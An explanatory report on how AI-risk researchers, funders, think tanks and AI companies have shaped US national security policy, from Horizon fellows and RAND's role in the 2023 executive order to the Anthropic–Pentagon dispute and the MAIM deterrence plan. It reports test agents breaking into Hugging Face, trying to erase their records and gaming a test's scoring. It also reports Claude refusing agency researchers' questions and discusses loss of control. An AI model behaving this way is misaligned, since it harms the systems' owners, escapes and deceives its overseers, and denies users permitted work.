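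Zwetsloot and his colleagues had set up the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy, and it became the Horizon Institute for Public Service. By October 2023 Horizon fellows were also working for Schumer's other two lieutenants, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, and for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was drafting a plan to license AI companies. Photographs show at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI that September, from which the press and the public were excluded. The Washington Examiner later counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

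A fellowship can lead to a longer stay in government. One fellow worked in support of export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and another studied them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Both received offers to stay. The Senate Commerce Committee hired its fellow full-time, although an aide there said the fellow had mostly worked on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research.

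Several offices said their fellows had only a limited role. Young's spokesperson said the senator's fellow specialised in biosecurity and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's office said senior aides always supervised its fellow. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Offices have a reason to play down a fellow's role, because senators don't want to appear to have taken a policy from a donor. But Open Philanthropy had advertised that fellows would draft legislation and explain technology to members, so it evidently expected them to do substantive policy work.

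### RAND and the 2023 executive order

The strongest case for influence concerns Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. The Washington Examiner reported that shortly before Biden signed it, Matheny told an internal meeting at RAND that its analyses had informed "a key executive action expected from the White House". Matheny may have overstated RAND's role to please his staff, but he was in a good position to know what it was.

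Cruz made a bigger claim in a September 2024 letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published. He accused RAND of an "outsized role" in drafting the order, particularly Section 4, which deals with safety and security. He cited a December 2023 Politico report that a senior information scientist, the title Alstott held, and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts. By Cruz's account, a RAND spokesperson had described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz was hostile to RAND, and much of his letter accused it of helping the administration censor social media. Even so, he and RAND agreed that it had proposed some of the order's contents, though they disagreed about how much.

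Cruz also wrote that the order captured all six recommendations in Alstott's Senate testimony. Alstott testified on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. Two of the recommendations were about screening orders for synthetic DNA. The table compares the other four, which were about AI, with the text of the executive order.

| Alstott's proposal | The order | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Report computing clusters of more than 10,000 advanced chips, secure them, and check who uses them for very large training runs | Owners must report large clusters, including location and total computing power. Commerce must propose identity checks for foreign cloud customers | Partly adopted |
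| Require developers to protect models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations from theft | Developers of models above the same threshold must report what protection they have | Partly adopted |
| Require independent assessments before, during and after training, and allow unsafe models to be held back | Developers must report the results of safety tests | Mostly absent |
| Create a safe harbour in which companies can share safety problems | Nothing similar in the parts on standards, reporting and infrastructure | Absent |

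The most suggestive match is the threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations used to train a model, which Alstott had described as several times more than any existing system had needed. The same round number is unlikely to have appeared in both documents by chance, but Alstott was not necessarily its source. If he was already in touch with the people drafting the order, he may have told the Senate about a figure that they had chosen, or that he and they had worked out together.

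The order is much weaker than what Alstott proposed in his testimony. He wanted something like the federal review of rocket launches, with an assessor who could block the release of an unsafe model. The order required companies to report their activities to the government, but they did not need its permission to continue. It also set a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological data, which his testimony had not proposed. Judging by this comparison, Cruz overstated the resemblance. RAND could still have drafted much of the reporting section, because drafters may write what an official asks for rather than what they would prefer.

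RAND staff also tried to influence Congress. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed licensing plan to people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations, and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND told Politico that the document was not yet final. RAND's safeguards include disclosing who paid for published research, but that rule does not cover unpublished drafts like this one, which may influence a bill more than a published study would.

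### What the critics objected to

The critics in Politico wanted Congress to deal first with the harm AI was already doing. Deborah Raji, a researcher at Berkeley, listed bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy, and called the focus on speculative dangers "almost like a caricature of the reality that we're experiencing". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had co-written the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, said one concern might displace the other because Congress pays attention to technology only briefly, and whoever has its attention then may get the only law it passes.

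RAND's spokesperson replied that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks and other effects at the same time. RAND's staff disagree among themselves. At an event described in a 2024 RAND newsletter, one researcher worried about gradual harms that would weaken institutions, and another about inequality. Open Philanthropy's first class of fellows included one who worked on fairness in public technology at the Center for Democracy and Technology. Fortune (2025) reported that the Biden administration also tried to curb the government's use of discriminatory AI tools. So Open Philanthropy's money did not keep present harms out of the discussion. It may still have reduced the attention they received, but nobody can observe what Congress would have discussed without it.

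Critics also argued that the network served the leading AI companies. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy and recommended the 2024 gift to RAND, was on Anthropic's board in October 2023. Raji feared that licences would protect such companies because few others could afford to comply. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said the industry was "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest.

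Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, denied that money was the motive and described the OpenAI payment as a grant for safety work. He said rules for the most advanced models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones, which build less dangerous systems. He and Raji may both be right, for different companies, because a start-up with a modest model would escape the rules, but one that wanted to compete with OpenAI would have to meet them with less money. Moskovitz promised to give away any profit from Anthropic, and in 2025 he transferred his stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. That weakens the charge of personal greed, but some conflict remains because his charity would then have a stake in the company's success.

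Conservatives made a similar case but blamed a different group. The Federalist (2024) accused organizations funded by Open Philanthropy of building a pipeline into the Biden administration to impose rules that Congress would not pass. Its example was Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher who had taken a senior post at the government's AI Safety Institute. Cruz added the complaint about companies, writing that large AI firms were shaping federal policy from the inside. Others have since accused the same network of encouraging rivalry with China. Cruz and Raji would agree on few policies, but both thought outsiders should be able to see who was paying.

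Horizon says it takes no positions on policy, does not choose which office a fellow joins and does not screen applicants for their views on extreme risks. However, an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the fellowship would consider people who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing "ideological diversity". Horizon's later description leaves that out. A person close to the institute told the Washington Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views. Some fellows have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI.

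Zwetsloot said he would rather the government had permanent experts so that it was not "overpowered by corporate lobbying", and hoped that fellowships like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. Politico found that supporters and critics agreed that the government was short of technical staff. Zwetsloot's comparison with corporate lobbying is also plausible, though the article does not total what the companies spent. The industry's access was evident in May 2026, when President Donald Trump called off the signing of an order on testing advanced AI while executives were already travelling to the ceremony. Fortune (2026) reported that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had played a key role in lobbying him against it. Trump signed a reduced version on 2 June, with a voluntary review and no new mandatory rules, according to the lobbying firm BGR (2026).

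### Access, selection and control

There is strong evidence that this channel gives AI risk researchers access to government. Donors and recipients have published many of the grants, Horizon names its fellows, and government records confirm some of the appointments. At a Senate subcommittee hearing on advanced technologies in September 2023, two of the three witnesses listed in U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-136* (2023) came from RAND and CSET. Senator Mitt Romney said the testimony had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

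Nobody has shown that a donor controlled an official's decisions. The records the Washington Examiner obtained document how Matheny hired Buchanan, who became a leading architect of restrictions on chip exports to China, but they contain no reported instruction from Open Philanthropy. Buchanan said that he had complied with all ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He had argued throughout his career for keeping the United States ahead of China in AI, so he did not need a donor to suggest the restrictions.

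That defence is incomplete, because a donor that picks people who already agree with it doesn't have to tell them what to do. The Washington Examiner itself notes that donors often support people who share their views, and that this gives the preferences of the wealthy more weight. Promises of independence, such as those from RAND, CSET and Horizon, address the charge that donors give orders, but they don't settle whether donors decide which experts policymakers hear from. Raji's complaint was about that selection of experts. Civil rights groups held their own briefing on Capitol Hill in September 2023, which Senator Cory Booker attended, but she thought they were far outmatched in money and organisation.

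Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Senators put it into their version of that year's defence bill. This is not enough to show that Horizon controlled Banks's policy, because many effective altruists favour export controls, but so do many China hawks with no ties to Horizon. An early draft with the fellow's name on it, or an aide's account of what Banks had planned before the fellow arrived, would help to show whether the fellow influenced the bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape it.

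Even successful drafting can have short-lived results. Trump repealed Biden's executive order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. RAND researchers had warned in 2024 that a new president could overturn the order and had advised Congress to consider something more permanent.

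## What changed when AI companies and advocacy groups began briefing officials directly?

Most of the AI experts whom officials met through think tanks and fellowships worked for neither the companies that build advanced AI nor the groups that campaign to restrain it. Since about 2023, those companies and groups have increasingly briefed officials themselves. Officials can now get better information than before, but often from people with stronger reasons to slant it. Companies can describe unpublished test results, which the researchers who came to Washington in 2018 did not have, but they also want to sell their models and avoid some rules. Campaigners may have nothing to sell, but they want Congress to pass a particular law.

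### A study that began with a briefing

Gladstone AI, a four-person company, gives government employees technical briefings on AI. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*, the brothers who run it, Jeremie and Edouard Harris, started briefing officials in 2021. Many officials agreed that the risks were significant but said another team was responsible for them. Late that year the brothers found an office that accepted responsibility, the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which already dealt with chemical, biological and nuclear dangers.

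More briefings followed, and in October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone, which had helped persuade the bureau that it needed a study, won the $250,000 contract. Consultants often find work this way, but the commission is therefore weak evidence that the department had reached its own view of the danger.

Jeremie Harris told VentureBeat that the department wanted "a neutral source of expert technical analysis". He said Gladstone had taken no outside funding and had no ties to any organisation with a stake in the result. Gladstone itself had a modest stake, since the report advised the government to invest heavily in educating officials about AI, which is the company's business.

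*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) drew on 13 months of work and conversations with more than 200 people, including officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, cloud computing providers, security experts and AI safety organisations. The most valuable conversations, some of them informal, were probably with employees of the leading AI companies, because these employees knew things their companies had not published. TIME reported that many safety workers at these companies seemed worried about the incentives behind their executives' decisions.

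These conversations were not a survey, though, and people who agree to talk about a danger may well be more worried than colleagues who don't. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, declined to comment to VentureBeat but endorsed a social media post that apparently criticised the study as unscientific. He was not neutral either, since the report's proposals could have restricted companies like his.

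### What Gladstone wanted the government to do

The report covered the deliberate use of AI as a weapon and the loss of control over AI, and argued that competition between companies made both more likely. It described the dangers as "WMD-like", or comparable to weapons of mass destruction, which suited a bureau whose job is to stop such weapons from spreading.

Harris and colleagues also adapted the idea of "breakout time" from nuclear policy, where it means how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. They used it to mean how long someone would need to train an AI system from scratch to match the best existing one. A government would first work out how much warning it needed to prepare for a new danger, then restrict chips and training so that nobody could break out in less time. As an example, they designed rules meant to ensure that training a model equal to GPT-4,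 then one of the most capable, would take at least 18 months even on pessimistic assumptions.

A limit on chips becomes less effective each year because programmers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power. The report acknowledged that controlling computing power might eventually become impractical. It suggested that a new agency could explore blocking the publication of research that makes AI training more efficient, but conceded that this might harm American companies and prove unworkable.

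The plan started with steps the executive branch could take within one to three years, including interim safety rules, tighter export controls and an observatory to track advanced AI. Officials would draw up contingency plans and a list of warning signs, and the government would pay for safety research. Congress would then create an agency to license advanced AI and establish civil and criminal liability for harm caused by advanced AI. Finally, the United States would seek an international agency to check that other countries followed similar rules.

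Two of the proposals went much further than anything the government was doing. One would have Congress outlaw training models above a certain amount of computing power. The other would have the authorities urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a copy, with violations possibly punishable by prison. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. Existing policy used such thresholds to decide which companies had to report to the government, and he expected that to continue unless there was an outside shock. He also asked whether a ban on publishing weights would just send open-source developers to Europe.

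David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, was more sympathetic. He told TheStreet in *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats". According to the report, some of its recommendations might be flawed and specialists should check them.

The State Department paid for the report, but the first page carries a disclaimer that the views in it are not those of the department or the government. An official confirmed to Matt Egan of CNN that the department had commissioned the report, but the department did not tell TIME whether it had added AI to the bureau's list of risks. The study was meant to inform that decision, so the decision would be the best evidence of whether the study had any effect.

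### From analysis to campaigning

The third author, Mark Beall, is a former Defense Department official who had been Gladstone's chief executive. He launched Americans for AI Safety on the day the report came out, to get Congress to pass an AI safety law by the end of 2024. The group was a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Beall's co-founder, Brendan Steinhauser, was a Republican consultant who had worked with the early Tea Party movement, and they presented the group as bipartisan.

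Jeremie Harris said that Gladstone had no part in the group or the timing of its launch. But Beall connected the group to the report, which he praised, telling VentureBeat that "now, the real work begins". Officials who had received the report as neutral analysis could reasonably wonder whether it had been the start of a campaign.

Gladstone then took its recommendations to Congress. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) announced a series of briefings and a policy guide that urged members to explore licensing, liability and whistleblower protection. In the same press release, it described itself as the first company to deliver an application powered by GPT-4 to the US Air Force. The small firm had been a contractor for one department, a supplier to another and an advocate in Congress, so a congressional aide would have had to ask which role it was playing in each meeting. That overlap does not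 make its analysis wrong, and few people had the knowledge to fill all three roles.

An advantage of open advocacy is that the audience knows what the speaker wants. Encode, for example, named the nuclear weapons provision it had worked on and the members of Congress who championed it. Beall's defence background also helped him with this audience, because a warning from someone who has worked at the Pentagon is harder to dismiss as science fiction. However, a former official's endorsement is better evidence that a concern is respectable than that a technical claim is true.

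### What the companies know

In February 2026, OpenAI published *AI and International Security* for readers in national security. In it, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) argue that security specialists cannot prepare for powerful AI without better information from the companies that build it. They compare this with the Cold War, when nuclear scientists supplied the technical knowledge behind deterrence and non-proliferation. Company researchers have built the systems they discuss, unlike most of the outsiders who engaged policymakers in 2018.

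Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI interviewed senior figures in national security, two of whom had shaped earlier debates about AI. Richard Danzig, the former navy secretary, said the most important thing for the armed forces is how well they absorb the technology. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, described leaders torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". None of the interviewees was confident of predicting how AI would affect international security or claimed to know the best course of action.

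The paper focuses on how AI could change the use of force and deterrence, the resources that make a country powerful, and governments' ability to understand what their rivals are doing. For each topic, it lists technical questions the companies could help answer, such as how much AI will lower the cost of cyber or chemical attacks.

One example concerns finding submarines, a problem RAND's nuclear analysts had studied in 2018. If AI sped up research on undersea sensors tenfold by 2030, the following decade would bring a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans to buy 12 Columbia-class submarines, each meant to serve for decades. Before the last of them first went to sea, the science of detecting it would be 50 years ahead of where planners expected it to be when that submarine retired. The paper presents this as a scenario, not a forecast. Defence planners could still use it to ask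 AI companies whether their models are speeding up sensor research and by how much.

OpenAI has an interest in how some of the paper's questions are answered. Pruet and colleagues chose to ask whether computing power will become a decisive resource for national power, though they leave the question open. A government that answered yes would have a reason to help companies build data centres, and OpenAI would probably benefit. The paper also includes little discussion of whether companies should build advanced AI systems at all, the question many AI risk researchers would ask first.

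Officials can discount some of a company's claims more than others. A company that reports a failed safety test is acting against its own interests, so the admission deserves some trust. When it reports that its model could change the balance of power, it is also advertising the model. Warnings about danger can be hard to judge, because a model that is dangerous in a rival's hands is usually one that customers will want.

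### Seeing it for themselves

One of OpenAI's interviewees said of officials, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Pruet and colleagues therefore want places where decision-makers can safely experiment with AI themselves. The same reasoning supports demonstrations by advocacy groups, since an official who watches a model break into a test computer will probably remember it longer than a chart.

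But whoever runs a demonstration chooses the task and can leave out failed attempts. Officials should ask how many attempts the model made, how much help it had and whether someone without a model could have done the same, though it would be even better if they chose the task themselves.

Agencies have learned a lot about AI models just by using them. Anthropic's model, Claude, was already in use in classified American military systems when the company fell out with the Pentagon, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, the Romanian newspaper Adevărul's summary of reporting by Al Jazeera and Reuters. Researchers at one agency found that Claude refused to answer some of their questions, and the government later used their experience in court.

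### A go-between with a safety mission

In June 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI, set up the Frontier Security Institute as an intermediary between AI companies and the government. The center's *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) calls the institute a "translation layer" for the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, Congress and allied institutions. The institute would start with the security of advanced models, how military and intelligence staff test and use them, and how the models affect stability between countries.

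Unlike GCRI in 2018, the institute has leaders who came from this community. Isaac Harris, the executive director, served 23 years in the navy and commanded a destroyer. He later advised the Secretary of Defense on China and technology security, and worked for the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, had been acting Secretary of Commerce, and the director of research, Aaron Frank, had worked at RAND.

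The Frontier Security Institute says in a preview version of its website, *Frontier AI Meets National Security*, that AI companies cannot legally exchange some findings with one another, so a neutral go-between could combine what each has learned. On another preview page, *For AI Researchers*, it promises independent tests of models and closed-door meetings between companies and officials, under the slogan "Translation, not lobbying". If the institute does this well, an official could compare several companies' results without relying on any one company's sales pitch.

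As a translator, the institute still chooses what to pass on. In the announcement, Isaac Harris worried that the security agencies would fall behind the companies, which is at least as much an argument for faster adoption as for caution. The announcement does not use the phrase "loss of control" or say who funds the institute. The institute is too new for anyone to tell whether it is saving the more alarming subjects for private meetings, where they might get a better hearing, or will come to serve its new audience's priorities at the expense of its parent organization's.

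### An incident to point to

Until the summer of 2026, people who briefed officials about loss of control relied mostly on arguments, laboratory experiments and wargames. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking abilities got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The agents also tried to erase records of their actions, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act*.

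After the incident, briefers could cite a date, a victim and a set of records that outsiders had examined. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported after an independent investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, so the attack looks more like cheating on an exam than a bid for power. That difference may not matter much to an official responsible for computer networks, because the agents broke in either way.

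The episode also showed the limits of relying on companies for information. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI says it found four days later that its agents were probably responsible. If an official had asked OpenAI about its agents on 17 July, the company could have given an honest but wrong answer. This is a good argument for outside investigators, since better access to a company does not reveal problems the company has not noticed.

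One of those investigators, Ajeya Cotra, spoke at a private Senate briefing on 16 September. Senator Bernie Sanders organised it. He also invited Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who had left Google in 2023 and warned of the dangers of AI. Axios reported that Sanders's letter to his colleagues cited the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic employee who thought that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, his former employer, took the dangers seriously.

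Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI was now designing better AI, and that "we need to slow down". Asked how long Congress had to act, he answered "maybe a year, but not much more than a year". He called the break-in a "little Chernobyl", a shrewd comparison for officials used to thinking about nuclear accidents, though nobody died at Hugging Face. The incident supports his claim that companies can lose control of agents they are testing. It provides very little evidence about when superintelligence will arrive, which was the basis for his deadline.

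Sanders had already proposed a law to pause AI development, so he was inviting colleagues to hear the case for a policy he supported. Axios described the event as bipartisan, but HuffPost Greece, drawing on an NBC report, counted one Republican senator attending. It also noted that the speakers were not under oath and that there was no transcript. Members may ask franker questions in private, but sceptical colleagues who stayed away cannot read the answers.

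The reactions came from people who were already concerned. Cumhuriyet's *Nobel ödüllü bilim insanı Geoffrey Hinton yapay zeka konusunda uyarıda bulundu*, a Turkish newspaper's account of the same NBC report, reports that Representative Ted Lieu said a science fiction scenario had just happened in real life and that people must control AI. Lieu had sponsored the 2023 bill against autonomous nuclear launches. Sanders said he sensed growing urgency among members of Congress. A member who had opposed new rules before the briefing and supported them afterwards would be better evidence of persuasion.

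Congress also heard from the industry in public that year. Three months earlier, the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had testified before a House subcommittee on cyber security and infrastructure. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026) contains his full written statement, so anyone can dispute it, which is rarely possible with private briefings by companies and campaigners.

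### A supplier that set limits

Companies can also try to influence the government through their terms of sale. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the company later sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes. The talks failed, and on 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

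Hegseth relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* attributes this largely to a difference in the laws' wording.

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |
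| Ruling | Unlawful, and a punishment for Anthropic's public statements | Lawful, even though Anthropic had no hostile intent |
| Position in late November 2026 | Blocked by a permanent injunction | In force, with a request for a rehearing pending |

The appeals court accepted that the Pentagon had a practical reason to worry. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government pointed to Claude's refusal to answer the agency researchers' questions and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic had later fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company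 could tamper with the military version of Claude after deployment. The judges thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could, in theory, send updates.

Both sides have a reasonable point. A commander needs to know that software will work when lives depend on it. But a limit a supplier writes into a contract is much easier to plan around than a hidden fault, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model. Anthropic argued in October that the ruling stretched a law designed for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor, and that American companies could now be punished for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*.

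The Pentagon and Anthropic describe the limits on Claude differently. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic barred its customers from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. That is far broader than the two uses Anthropic says it objected to. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which reproduces his remarks, also relays a CNBC report that the military used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. In May, Michael had described Mythos, Anthropic's model for finding and fixing software flaws, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was dealing with. Although the Pentagon had shut Anthropic out of its supply chain, officials still had to understand what the company's models could do.

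Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business. If so, its concern about these uses is probably more than marketing, although a reputation for restraint may also attract other customers. Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, and its stock-market investors may be less willing to lose government contracts over a principle.

On 18 November, the administration asked the full appeals court not to rehear Anthropic's case, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably grant a rehearing, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

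The appeals court found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public advocacy on AI safety. Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*, reported that a think tank aligned with President Trump still cited the company's statements about the threats advanced AI poses to the world when it urged the court not to rehear the case. Other companies have reason to consider this when deciding how frankly to warn officials about their models.

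## Does presenting AI risk as a national security problem help or harm?

People who brief national security officials about AI tend to talk about threats, rivals and defence, and much less about consumer protection, rights or ethics. Supporters of this framing say it brings catastrophic risk to the attention of people who can act on it. Critics think it encourages an AI race that makes a catastrophe more likely.

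### Why speak the language of threats?

The practical argument for the national security framing is that it involves agencies with the power to act. The Commerce Department can stop a chip sale, the intelligence agencies can try to find out what a foreign laboratory is building, and the Pentagon can refuse to buy a system that fails its tests. Agencies that protect consumers or civil rights have few powers like these. Security agencies, including the State Department bureau that commissioned Gladstone AI's report, also have long experience with dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses.

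The framing also appeals to both parties. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold called countering China's AI ambitions a rare point of agreement between Democrats and Republicans. By contrast, only one Republican senator attended Bernie Sanders's private briefing on the dangers of AI, according to one report. The comparison is rough, because Sanders's politics may have put some Republicans off regardless of the subject.

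The parties can agree about China without agreeing about catastrophic risk. A senator can vote to keep chips from China and still vote against every limit on American developers. Researchers who present AI risk as a national security problem are betting that concern about China will lead to concern about AI itself.

### The plan in "Superintelligence Strategy"

In March 2025, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*, which tries to fit AI risk into a complete national security strategy. They were unusually well placed to get a hearing in Washington. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and Wang was then running Scale AI, a data company that worked for the Pentagon.

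Their strategy has three parts. For competitiveness, the United States would use AI to strengthen its economy and armed forces, and would make more of its advanced chips at home in case a conflict over Taiwan cut off the supply. For nonproliferation, it would keep advanced chips, model weights and dangerous capabilities away from terrorists and other rogue actors, much as governments guard the ingredients of nuclear and chemical weapons. The third part, deterrence, applies to the great powers and is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

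*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) restates the reasoning in reply to critics. If the United States were about to build a superintelligence that it alone controlled, the system might develop drones, missile defences and cyberweapons faster than anyone else could respond, and might eventually let the United States disarm a nuclear rival. Leaders in Moscow or Beijing would be foolish to rely on an American promise not to use the system.

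Hendrycks and Khoja think the most likely route to such a system is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then grow too large for anyone to close. People would also supervise very little of the work, so they could lose control of the AI. A rival therefore has reason to fear the project whether it succeeds or fails.

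A rival can disrupt a country's attempt to dominate AI, because advanced AI depends on data centres that are enormous, give off a lot of heat and are hard to put underground. A government might start by secretly corrupting a training run, move on to open cyberattacks, and finally bomb the buildings or their power supply. If American leaders expect this, they have less reason to try for dominance. Chinese leaders can reason the same way about their own projects.

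Strategists call this deterrence by denial, because the threat is that the project will fail. Nuclear deterrence mostly works by threatening to punish an attacker afterwards with losses greater than its gains. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the nuclear comparison is loose, and think American efforts to disrupt Iran's nuclear programme are a closer parallel to MAIM.

Because Hendrycks and Khoja don't expect threats alone to keep the peace, they want governments to discuss in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. Responses would start with small steps that give the other side time to back down. Data centres would stand far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Eventually governments would inspect one another's data centres, and Hendrycks and Khoja hope the threat of sabotage will persuade them to let inspectors in.

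Under the plan, security officials would also have to leave some of their country's most valuable computers open to attack, because a heavily protected project would look like a bid for dominance. Yet the nonproliferation part of the strategy requires enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model. American data centres would therefore have to be protected against criminals but still vulnerable to China, which would be difficult to achieve and is an unusual request to make of the Pentagon.

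The public case for MAIM put more emphasis on winning. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published in TIME, described MAIM as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" as well as to prevent escalation. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, urged policymakers to adopt the strategy partly "to ensure U.S. leadership". These phrases suit a Washington audience, but MAIM is supposed to be stable because neither side can win. Chinese officials who read the public case might conclude that Americans wanted the threat of sabotage to apply only to China.

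### Could the threat of sabotage work?

A government has to know what its rival is building before it can threaten to stop it. In his AI Frontiers essay, Arnold argues that chips, computing power and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because better algorithms matter too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations with a model that cost much less to develop than leading American ones. American spies might overlook the next such advance, or they might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a rush to build superintelligence.

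Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose analysts examine 1,000 suspicious developments, 50 of which are real bids for dominance. If they correctly flag 90 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flag 10 per cent of the others, 95 of their 140 alarms will be false. The figures are invented, but the problem arises whenever analysts are looking for something rare.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They are right, but a government that has prepared attacks and announced its willingness to use them can act on a false alarm more quickly. Inspections would help more, but *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, finds the reasoning circular. States need inspections to tell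 when a rival has gone too far, but the rival will admit inspectors only if threatened, and states cannot target that threat properly without inspections.

Governments would also have to decide when a rival's AI development justifies an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, points out that a nuclear attack is a clear red line, whereas a country can automate its AI research gradually, so a rival might never find a step big enough to justify attacking. MIRI adds that a recursion could move too fast for anyone to respond, though Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections have it taking months or years.

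Their main reply is that vague red lines can still deter rivals. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could lead to a nuclear response, and no rival has tried to find out exactly where the line is. The comparison only partly supports their argument, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a company could automate much of its research without outsiders knowing.

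Sabotage might not stop a project anyway, because developers can return to the last good version of a model if someone corrupts its training. MIRI notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have reached. Players in tabletop exercises about superintelligence have often sabotaged each other's projects, but the essay's author had never seen them halt one. The essay objects to MAIM because it would act too late, not because it relies on force. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, wrote in 2023 that countries in a moratorium on advanced AI should be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. The essay suggests drawing the line much earlier than MAIM does, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of large numbers of them.

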